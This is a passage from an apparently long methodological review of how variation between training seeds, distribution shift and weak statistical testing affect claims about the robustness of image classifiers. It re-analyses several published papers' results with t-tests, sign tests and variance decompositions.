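For problems with two classes, Jordan also derives the size of the spread from a property called class-wise calibration. For example, about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats. In general, among images that a share $q$ of runs label positive, about a share $q$ are positive. A run is wrong on a positive image with probability $1-q$ and on a negative one with probability $q$, so the average error is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. If a run's result on each image is treated as an independent coin toss, its variance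 is $q(1-q)$, half the average error. The variance of the test score is then about the error rate divided by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of test images. With 5% error and 10,000 images, this gives an SD of 0.16 points without any retraining. The formula closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

Independence develops only with longer training. After four epochs, the SD was 0.56 points, and 0.52 of that reflected real differences between networks. A pilot that shortens training to save compute would therefore badly overestimate the spread of fully trained networks.

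### Lucky seeds on shifted images

The coin-toss account fails when test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated how much they really differed on five test sets, after removing the variation caused by having a limited number of images.

| Test set | Content | SD of real accuracy, points | Variance relative to ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
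| ImageNet validation | ordinary photographs | 0.034 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 | 1 |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual settings | 0.179 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-R | drawings and other renditions | 0.181 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 | 13.1 |

Jordan summarizes variance as at least six times larger under distribution shift, using ImageNet-V2 as the reference. Compared with the original validation set, it is 28 to 57 times larger. He calculates that, on ImageNet-Sketch, 50 runs will on average include two networks whose true accuracies differ by more than a percentage point.

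None of these sets contains ImageNet-C corruptions, but the same reasoning applies to the ResNet-50 results. If errors on different images are independent, the variance in accuracy for a given average is largest when every image is equally hard. On pixelate, with 50,000 images and 19.7% accuracy, independent errors can produce an SD of at most 0.18 points, but the observed SD was 2.4. On brightness the limit is 0.22 and the observed SD was 0.3, so much of that spread could come from the finite test set. A larger set of photographs would make clean scores more stable, but on pixelated images only more training runs can make a method's average more precise.

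Yang and colleagues also tested their eight networks on ImageNetV2-C, which applies corruptions to the ImageNet-V2 photographs. The eight seeds ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, apart from one tie, and the correlation was 0.99. This is direct evidence that a seed's advantage on corrupted images can carry over to different photographs.

A network that scores well on one kind of shift because of a lucky training run may not score well on another. Among Jordan's 1,000 networks, scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had a correlation of about 0.37, probably because both sets contain many sketch-like pictures. Every other pair of test sets had a correlation below 0.1. A researcher who keeps the best of five ResNet-50 runs on pixelate can expect it to score about 2.8 points above the average run. That network would be better at pixelated images, but the 2.8-point gain would not be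 evidence about the training method and may not carry over to fog.

D'Amour and colleagues attribute such differences to underspecification: many different networks fit the training task equally well, and the seed determines which one training produces. These networks perform about the same on the clean test but differ on a corrupted one. They support this with a permutation test of whether the networks' accuracies vary more than they would if errors fell on networks at random. For ResNet-50 the p-value was 0.002 on ObjectNet and 0.20 on clean ImageNet, which agrees with Jordan's results. Jordan considers the reason for the extra variance unknown, but he cites a theory, worked out for a much simpler model, in which the initial weights affect the outcome more when images are unlike the training data.

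Changing the training method can change the spread of accuracy between runs as well as the mean. Jordan weakened CIFAR-10 training by removing either 80% of the training images or data augmentation. Each change lowered accuracy to 87.5%, but the networks without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs. Many robustness methods are new forms of augmentation, so their variance may differ from that of their baselines, which favours Welch's test for unpaired runs.

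### An extreme case: certified robustness

Scores that depend on the worst case can vary far more than average accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no pixel change within a given limit alters the network's answer. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They tried to certify each network on 100 images.

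On MNIST, the networks' ordinary accuracy had an SD of 0.057 points. At one limit on the pixel changes, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with an SD of 28.9 points, about 500 times as large. That ratio is somewhat inflated because Le and Cao stopped each training run once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The SD of 28.9 points is still far larger than chance in the choice of images would produce, since independent results on 100 images would give an SD of at most 5 points.

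The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six limits tested, the SD was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and independent results alone could produce an SD of 4 to 5 points. The split-half check fits this explanation: the correlation between the networks' scores on two halves of 50 images was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on Mars. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not stay lucky, and they doubt that more test images would help. For Mars, more images probably would reduce the spread noticeably, although with ten networks a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

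They also list the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2 to 10 points and are reported without confidence intervals. They trained their own networks in the ordinary way, but networks in such papers are usually trained for certifiability, which could make the spread between training runs quite different.

### The shape of the distribution

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check 122 of the resulting distributions for normality, 28 from image classifiers and 94 from models that forecast time series such as traffic and electricity data. With 100 runs, this test can detect departures from normality too small to matter, so they also looked at its statistic $W$, which is 1 for a perfect fit to the normal distribution, and counted values below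 0.95 as a substantial departure.

| | Distributions | Failed the test at 0.05 | Substantial departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| Forecasting | 94 | 59 | 37 |

If all 28 image distributions were normal, one or two would fail by chance, so 12 failures show that exact normality is not the rule. Some of the failures probably have a harmless cause. Five come from the six pretrained networks, which scored between 97% and 99.6% on test sets of 420 or 1,020 images. These networks make so few mistakes that their accuracy can take only a few different values.

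Both substantial departures came from ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and each distribution has a tail of poor runs. On CIFAR-10 the SD was 0.61 points, compared with 0.22 for the shallower ResNet-20 and 0.17 for the deeper ResNet-110. ResNet-110's training began with a warm-up phase because the network otherwise had trouble converging. ResNet-56 had no warm-up, which may have destabilised some of its runs. Because (0.61/0.17)² is about 13, detecting the same small gain between ResNet-56 variants takes roughly 13 times as many seeds as between ResNet-110 variants.

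Coakley and Gundersen take their results as support for non-parametric tests. Caution about t-tests is reasonable for forecasting models, where one distribution had a skewness of 8.4, but the case is weak for image classifiers. All 28 of their skewness values lie between −0.94 and 0.45, while a standard lognormal distribution, the kind on which t-tests performed poorly in simulations, has a skewness of 6.2. Skew matters mainly when only one of the two methods has a tail of failed runs, and then the Wilcoxon test is unreliable too. For image classifiers, a t-test on seed averages seems the better default, combined with a check of the individual runs for failures like those of ResNet-56.

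These results all come from clean test sets, and scores on corrupted ones might have longer tails. The best of Yang and colleagues' eight runs on ImageNet-C scored 1.8 points above the next best, while the other seven spanned only 1.6 points. This is at most a hint of a longer tail, because it rests on a single run.

### Whether a shared seed number makes a pair

Bouthillier and colleagues highly recommend pairing runs by using the same seed for both methods. They justify this partly by giving the SD of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$. For independent runs, the SD is actually $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$, which is about 29% smaller when the two SDs are equal, so they overstate how much pairing can reduce it.

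Jordan's experiments allow an estimate of the correlation between matched runs, which determines the real saving. He gave the initial weights, the order of the training images and the augmentation their own separate seeds, then fixed two of the three and varied the third. If two runs of one method share some random choices, the correlation between their scores is roughly

$$\rho \approx 1 - \frac{\text{variance with the shared choices fixed}}{\text{variance with everything random}}$$

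After 64 epochs, the SD was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied. This gives a correlation of about 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero with 4,000 runs. After four epochs, fixing the image order and augmentation reduced the variance by 26%, giving a correlation of about 0.26. This is still below the 0.31 required for pairing to help with five seeds.

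The shared choices matter little because training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how the same sensitivity changes during training. They copied a partly trained network, slightly altered the copy, and trained both with identical image order, augmentation and arithmetic. Then they averaged the two sets of final weights in various proportions and measured the training loss of each mixture. If the loss is higher for the mixtures than for either network, the networks have settled into different solutions. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably caused this,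 but the same change later did not. Wider or shallower networks and a longer warm-up made training more stable but did not remove the sensitivity near the start.

A new robustness method changes far more than one weight, usually from the first training step, so pairing two runs that share only a seed number is unlikely to be useful. In image classifiers, this early divergence seems to keep the seed from leading both methods to the same solution. In Sharma's simulated economy, by contrast, paired runs typically had a correlation of 0.9, which made each one about as informative as ten unpaired runs.

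These results call for caution for two reasons. Kwok and colleagues compared solutions rather than test scores, and networks with different solutions could still have correlated accuracy. Jordan's estimate concerns clean accuracy, where the variation between runs is mostly random and a shared seed cannot align it. Networks differ in more lasting ways on corrupted images, and if the initial weights help to determine those differences, sharing them could produce a real correlation, which neither experiment measured.

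Pretrained weights are a better basis for pairing than seeds. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it in language models. If researchers fine-tune each of several separately pretrained networks with both methods, the two results from each network share a substantial starting point, and the unit of the paired test is the pretrained network instead of the seed.

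## Published robustness claims re-examined

A published comparison usually includes only a table of averages, perhaps with a standard deviation and occasionally a p-value. This is much less than a large retraining experiment provides, but it can still be enough to check how strong the evidence for a gain is.

### How often papers test their claims

Demšar reviewed the papers accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that compared models by a performance score. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of them used some procedure for an overall comparison. Fewer ran statistical tests, because these procedures include plain averages and counts of wins. Almost all the tests were t-tests between pairs of methods, and only a few papers a year corrected for running many of them.

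Later surveys suggest that habits have changed slowly. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) covers papers on algorithms that search for solutions by imitating natural selection, and found statistical tests in 49% of them and corrections for multiple tests in 14%. The *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* found that studies typically reported four results per model and task as a measure of variance, but only about half used a different seed for each experiment. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten highly cited computer vision papers from 2016 to 2020 and found no measure of uncertainty or hypothesis test in any of them. Trosten acknowledges that the survey is small, with only ten papers and one reader.

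Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from the MICCAI 2023 conference on classifying medical images or outlining structures in them (segmentation). More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. In the classification papers, the best method's median lead over the second best was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

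For the 174 papers that gave enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the winner. For classification, their calculation resembles McNemar's test. Suppose two classifiers correctly classify 75% and 74% of 500 images, and both are right on 67%. Then 40 images favour the winner and 35 favour the runner-up. If all outcomes were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the runner-up is at least as good is 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it would be 5%. Among the 174 papers, this probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. For the segmentation papers, the corresponding figures were 53% and 25%.

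At 28%, the winner is still more likely to be the better method, so those figures do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The calculation also depends on how often both classifiers are right on the same image, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median they had measured with five network architectures on 12 tasks. For classifiers too accurate for 67% to be possible, they used the lowest possible value, which implies that the two classifiers never fail on the same image. Real classifiers often share mistakes, so this overstates the role of chance, but the effect is modest for a one-point lead. With accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images, the probability is 31% under their assumption and 25% if the runner-up also misclassifies half of the images the winner gets wrong.

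The survey also leaves out the variation caused by random training seeds, because it treats each trained network as fixed and considers only the choice of test images. That choice matters a lot in medical imaging, with 500 images. Corruption benchmarks use 10,000 or 50,000 photographs, so most of the uncertainty about a training method comes from the seeds.

### A gain tested on 57 differences

Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, propose a type of network called ChainzRule. Its neurons apply learned cubic polynomials instead of a fixed activation function, and its training objective includes a penalty on sensitivity:

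$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\partial h^{(l)}}{\partial x}\right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $x$ is the input image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when small changes in the image cause large changes inside the network, so it is reasonable to expect a network trained with this penalty to be more robust to noise.

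The CIFAR-10 experiment compares a small residual network that ends in the new layers with a network of the same size that ends in ordinary layers, each trained with three seeds. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy over all 19 corruption types is 61.5% with the ordinary layers and 63.8% with the new ones.

| Corruption group | Types | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
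| Noise | 4 | 4.40 | 3.15 (speckle) | 5.80 (impulse) |
| Blur | 5 | 2.37 | 0.63 (motion) | 5.23 (glass) |
| Weather | 5 | 2.26 | 0.91 (brightness) | 4.01 (frost) |
| Digital | 5 | 0.65 | −0.32 (pixelate) | 1.29 (contrast) |
| All | 19 | 2.31 | | |

The gain does not depend on including the four extra types. On the standard 15 it is slightly larger, at 2.4 points.

Martnishn and Anderson check that the improvement is not due to chance by running a single t-test on all 57 paired differences, one for each combination of corruption type and seed. It gives $t = 4.33$ and $p = 6\times10^{-5}$, and a Wilcoxon test on the same differences gives $p = 3\times10^{-4}$. They fairly describe the Wilcoxon result as confirming robustness to non-normality, but both tests assume the 57 differences are independent, and the differences come from three pairs of networks.

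They add that the result remains significant after Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.0063. They do not say which tests the correction covers, but the threshold equals 0.05/8, so there were probably eight. The exact number hardly matters, because a p-value of $6\times10^{-5}$ would remain significant even after correction for 800 tests. But correcting for multiple tests does not fix a test that counts the same networks 19 times.

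### What the table reveals about the seeds

The paper's 19 averages and its $t$ statistic are enough to estimate how the 57 differences varied, although the paper does not list the individual differences. The estimate assumes that each difference is one corruption type's result for one seed, averaged over severities; that the table averages the same three seeds; and that no results are missing. The published p-value matches $t = 4.33$ with 56 degrees of freedom, which supports this reading.

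The $t$ statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error, so we can solve for the standard deviation of the differences:

$$s = \frac{\bar d\,\sqrt{n}}{t} = \frac{2.31\times\sqrt{57}}{4.33} \approx 4.03$$

The total sum of squared deviations is therefore $56\times4.03^2 \approx 911$. The squared deviations of the table's 19 averages from their mean add up to 57.1. Each average is over three seeds, so differences between corruption types account for $3\times57.1\approx171$ of the total. The remaining 740 is variation between seeds within a corruption type. Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives the mean squares.

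| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between corruption types | 171 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Between seeds, within a type | 740 | 38 | 19.5 |

If the 57 differences were independent and the true gain were the same for every type, both mean squares would estimate the same variance. If the true gain varied between types, which is likely for a method that seems to help most with noise, the first would tend to be larger than the second, but it is only half as large.

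A seed effect shared by all corruption types would explain this, because it spreads out the three differences within each type but moves all 19 averages together.

The evidence for a shared effect is suggestive but not conclusive. If the differences were independent and normal with equal variances, and there were no true variation between types, the ratio of the mean squares would be this low about 5% of the time. True variation between types would make a ratio this low rarer, and unequal variances could make it more common, for example if a few noise types accounted for most of the seed variation.

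If there is no shared effect, each of the three seed averages is a mean of 19 independent values and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19.5/19} = 1.0$ points. We estimate that a t-test on these averages would then give $t = 3.96$ with two degrees of freedom, and $p \approx 0.06$.

If there is a seed effect shared across types, the between-type mean square of 9.5 is the best estimate of ordinary variation, or an upper limit if true gains differ between types. Ordinary variation then accounts for about $36\times9.5 = 343$ of the sum of squares of 740, leaving 397 for the two degrees of freedom for seeds. The seed averages have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, $t$ falls to 1.24, and $p$ is about 0.34. If true gains differ between types, the seed effect must be larger, and $p$ can rise to about 0.46.

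| One observation is | Number | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| a corruption type with one seed | 57 | 4.33 | 0.00006 |
| a corruption type's average over seeds | 19 | 5.66 | 0.00002 |
| a corruption group's average | 4 | 3.14 | 0.05 |
| a seed's average, no shared effect | 3 | 3.96 | 0.06 |
| a seed's average, with the estimated shared effect | 3 | 1.24 | 0.34 |

The tests on corruption averages treat the trained networks as fixed, so they address only whether these networks would also differ on other corruption types. Even for that question, the smallest p-value is doubtful. Four of the 19 types are similar kinds of noise, and averaging within groups of corruption types raises the p-value to 0.05.

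If the shared effect were as large as estimated, the pooled test would give a significant result more than half the time when two methods were equally good, in experiments with 19 corruption types and three seeds.

### What three more numbers would settle

The paper shows that three ChainzRule networks were on average 2.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than three ordinary networks, with gains on 18 of the 19 corruption types. The choice of photographs can't explain this gain, because even if each pair of networks disagreed on a quarter of the images, the standard error from having only 10,000 photographs would be at most half a point. It is less clear whether the training method causes the gain, since the 95% interval for the true average gain runs from −0.2 to 4.8 points without a shared seed effect, and from −5.7 to 10.3 points with the estimated effect.

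Martnishn and Anderson could narrow this down without training anything, by listing the three seed averages they already have. If these were 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5, the t-test would give $p = 0.002$, and the concern about a shared effect would disappear. If they were 5.8, 1.7 and −0.6, which fits the estimate above, most of the gain would come from one pair of networks. *Phantom Gains* lists the accuracy change for each seed for one of its training methods (5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points), so readers can see that the three seeds agree. One seed had originally been tested on more problems than the other two, so the paper also rescored it on the same 175 problems to make sure that differences between seeds did not come from the choice of problems.

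The paper does list clean accuracy for each seed.

| Seed | Ordinary network | ChainzRule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1337 | 85.24 | 85.30 | +0.06 |
| 2024 | 83.25 | 83.67 | +0.42 |
| 1339 | 83.37 | 83.60 | +0.23 |

The networks in each pair have very similar accuracy on clean images, although accuracy differs by about two points between seeds. Something in the setup seems to make runs with the same seed similar, so pairing may work better here than in most comparisons of image classifiers. But networks that agree closely on clean images may not do so on corrupted ones. The difference between paired networks varies across seeds by a few tenths of a point on clean images and by several points within a corruption type.

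Three seeds would still be weak evidence for a claim about the method, since a sign-flip test on them can't give a p-value below 0.25. If the seed averages really have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, detecting a gain of 2.3 points with 80% power takes about 18 pairs. If the standard deviation is 1.0 points, six pairs would probably be plenty. The networks have only about 294,000 parameters, so either experiment should take little compute.

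The same limit applies to the paper's result on projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for small pixel changes that cause mistakes. Martnishn and Anderson report a gain of 1.04 ± 0.60 points against this attack. If 0.60 is the standard deviation over three seeds, the t-test gives $p \approx 0.09$. If it is the standard error, $p \approx 0.22$.

Their experiments on handwritten digits are much better designed. They compare networks with and without the sensitivity penalty at four sizes, with two activation functions and three seeds, which makes 24 pairs. The 99th percentile of sensitivity to the input, a measure of the worst spikes, is lower with the penalty in all 24 pairs (sign test, $p \approx 10^{-7}$). This analysis also pools results, but each pair consists of two newly trained networks, so no network counts twice. The result is strong evidence that the penalty reduces sensitivity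 as intended, and it makes a real gain in robustness more plausible.

### Seventy-five conditions and one trained network

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the corrupted images it receives, without using their labels. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares three methods. BN-Adapt recalculates the means and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. TENT does the same and also adjusts a small set of parameters to make the network's predictions more confident. EATA works like TENT but skips images that seem unreliable or redundant.

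They apply all three to one network downloaded from RobustBench and test it on the 15 standard corruption types at five severities, with 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions.

| Method | Average gain over no adaptation | 95% bootstrap interval | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | 12.17 | 9.40 to 15.10 | $5.3\times10^{-13}$ |
| TENT | 13.29 | 10.28 to 16.29 | $3.8\times10^{-13}$ |
| EATA | 12.25 | 9.41 to 15.21 | $4.9\times10^{-13}$ |

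Each p-value is calculated with the conditions as the sample, so it is relevant to whether adaptation would also help this network under other, similar conditions. No such test is necessary for the 75 conditions in the benchmark, because an average gain of 12 or 13 points on 10,000 photographs is far larger than the choice of photographs could produce.

For other conditions, $10^{-13}$ overstates the evidence, because the five severities of fog are not independent kinds of damage. TENT's gain averages 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. If corruption types are the units, these group averages alone imply a standard error of at least 2.2 points, compared with about 1.5 implied by the published interval. A 95% interval would then span at least about 8.5 to 18 points. A t-test on the four group averages gives $p \approx 0.07$. Adaptation clearly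 helps this network with many kinds of corruption, but the gain varies so much between kinds that the average is a poor guide to the gain on a new kind.

The paper uses only one network, so none of its p-values measure variation between networks. Guha Majumdar and Saha acknowledge this limitation. It matters less for a gain of 13 points than it would for a half-point gain, since other networks would have to respond very differently to reverse it. It matters more for their finer results, such as the conditions in which adaptation does harm.

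They found that each method lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly mild corruptions on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. For instance, TENT lowers accuracy by 1.14 points at the lowest severity of brightness. For this network, 10,000 images are enough to test that loss. The unadapted network makes at most 1,000 errors there and the adapted one at most 1,114, so only one of the two is right on at most 2,114 images. McNemar's test therefore gives $p \le 0.013$, and a much smaller value if the two make many of the same mistakes. A reader who picked the largest of 75 losses would need to correct for that choice, and other networks would need to be tested to see whether they show the same pattern.

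### Overlapping intervals and paired methods

The intervals for the three methods overlap almost completely, and Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that readers should not be confident in the methods' ranking. That caution is understandable, but the intervals cannot show whether the ranking is reliable.

Each interval is wide because the gain over the unadapted network varies between conditions, from a small loss on mild brightness to 40 points on severe impulse noise. Nearly all of that variation is common to the three methods. Subtracting EATA's accuracy from TENT's in each condition removes the shared variation, so the difference between them varies much less than either method's gain.

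The paper doesn't report a test of these differences, but it gives enough information for a lower limit on its result. Write $d_i$ for TENT's lead over EATA in condition $i$. The average of $d_i$ is 1.04 points and the average of $|d_i|$ is 1.08. These two averages are so close that EATA can rarely be ahead by much. Its leads add up to about 1.5 points over all 75 conditions, while TENT's add up to about 80. TENT's largest lead is 3.00 points, on impulse noise at severity 5. No difference is larger than that in either direction, so

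$$\frac{1}{75}\sum_i d_i^2 \;\le\; 3.00\times\frac{1}{75}\sum_i |d_i| \;=\; 3.24$$

The variance of the differences is then at most $3.24 - 1.04^2 = 2.16$, so their standard deviation is at most 1.5 points and the standard error of the average lead is at most 0.17. The paired $t$ statistic is therefore at least 6. The same limit on the standard deviation holds if we average the severities first and use the 15 corruption types as units. The standard error is then at most 0.39, so $t$ is at least 2.6 and $p$ is at most about 0.02.

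The evidence that TENT outperforms EATA on this network is much stronger than the overlapping intervals suggest. Readers can draw the same conclusion from the published numbers for many similar comparisons, as long as the paper reports how the paired differences vary.

The lead may still not apply to EATA in general, because Guha Majumdar and Saha tested their own version of it. Their redundancy filter discards an image if the network's prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. If earlier predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes, a fully confident prediction would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ to their average, whatever its class. The filter would therefore reject nearly every image after the first few batches. Without images to learn from, EATA reduces to BN-Adapt, which may explain why their accuracies differ by only 0.09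 points on average. A looser filter could change the ranking, and no statistical test on these results could reveal whether it would.

### Eight runs compared with one

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues use the first five epochs of training to find parts of a network's first stage whose output changes little when an image is corrupted. They then keep the most stable half, replace the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of it, and leave this stage unchanged for the remainder of training.

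The eight ResNet-18 runs trained with this method averaged 35.4% on ImageNet-C, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The paper's table of seeds lists only one baseline result, 32.9%, and the same value appears in all its other ResNet-18 comparisons, so it seems to come from a single run.

All eight runs beat the baseline, by 2.5 points on average. How convincing this is depends on how we treat the 32.9%.

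| Treatment of the baseline | Test | p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean of the baseline method | One-sample t-test, $t = 7.1$ | 0.0002 |
| One run, with the same standard deviation as the new method | Two-sample t-test, $t = 2.4$ | 0.05 |
| One run, no assumption about shape | Mann–Whitney test | 0.22 |

The top row would be right only if the baseline had no variation between seeds. If it varies as much as the new method, the standard error of the gain is $1.0\times\sqrt{1 + 1/8} = 1.06$ points, and nearly all of it comes from the single baseline run. Extra runs of the new method can't reduce it below 1.0. The rank test's p-value can't go below 0.22 because, if all nine runs are interchangeable, the baseline run has a 1 in 9 chance of being the worst and the same chance of being the best.

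Without the exceptional run at 37.6%, the t-test's p-value would drop from 0.05 to about 0.006 even though the average gain would shrink to 2.2 points, because the standard deviation would halve. This doesn't justify excluding the run, but it shows how much the middle row depends on one unusual value and the assumption of normality.

There is no sign that Yang and colleagues reported a lucky seed. In their other ResNet-18 tables, the standard version of their method usually scores 34.8%, which is lower than seven of the eight runs.

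### Why the breadth of a comparison matters

The strongest evidence for Yang and colleagues' method is in their paper's two main tables. They trained many architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, with several augmentation methods and training recipes. The tables contain 28 comparisons on full ImageNet, each between a baseline network and one trained with their method. The mCE on ImageNet-C is lower with the method in all 28, by 1.3 to 7.6 points (3.3 on average).

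These pairs consist of different networks, so they are much closer to independent repetitions than 15 corruption types tested on one network. If each pair were equally likely to favour either side, 28 wins out of 28 would have a two-sided p-value of about $10^{-8}$, so seed variation alone is not a plausible explanation. However, a systematic difference between the baselines and the new runs, such as slightly different training code, could push all 28 in the same direction, and no test on the pairs would reveal it. The single ResNet-18 baseline is a much less serious weakness alongside 27 other comparisons than it would be by itself.

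The same 28 pairs give a less impressive result on ImageNet-C̄, the benchmark that Mintun and colleagues designed to look different from ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark | mCE falls | mCE rises | No change | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 28 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-C̄ | 16 | 10 | 2 | 0.65 |

A t-test on the 28 differences for ImageNet-C̄ gives $p \approx 0.01$, but a sign test gives 0.33. The average fall comes largely from three networks that improve by 3 points or more (VGG19, and the versions of MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-base trained with a modern recipe), while many others hardly change. The method therefore seems to help reliably with the corruptions in ImageNet-C and only sometimes with others. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues select stable parts of the network using images with altered contrast and added noise, and both kinds of damage also occur in ImageNet-C.

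The eight seeds also help judge the paper's smaller comparisons. Yang and colleagues chose the details of their method by trying several variants of each step on ResNet-18, apparently with one run per variant. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. In one table, five ways of modifying the copied parts score between 35.3% and 35.6%. The best becomes the default, but the scores are too close to distinguish. What seems to be the same default version scores 34.3%, 34.8%, 34.9% and 35.6% in different tables. By contrast, keeping only the top 5% of the stable parts lowers accuracy to 28.2%, a drop far too large to attribute to the seed.

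Choosing variants by their ImageNet-C scores could have inflated the reported gain. For ResNet-18, the average over the eight seeds is higher than the 34.8% in the other tables, which is evidence against such inflation.

According to the paper's timings, a standard 90-epoch run of ResNet-50 took about 57 hours on its hardware, which helps to explain why so many of its results come from single runs. But dividing the same nine runs more evenly would have given a more precise estimate of the gain. If both methods have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, eight runs of the new method and one of the baseline give a standard error of 1.06 points, while five and four would give 0.67. Adding two baseline runs to the existing nine would reduce it to 0.68 and give about 90% power to confirm a gain of 2.5 points.
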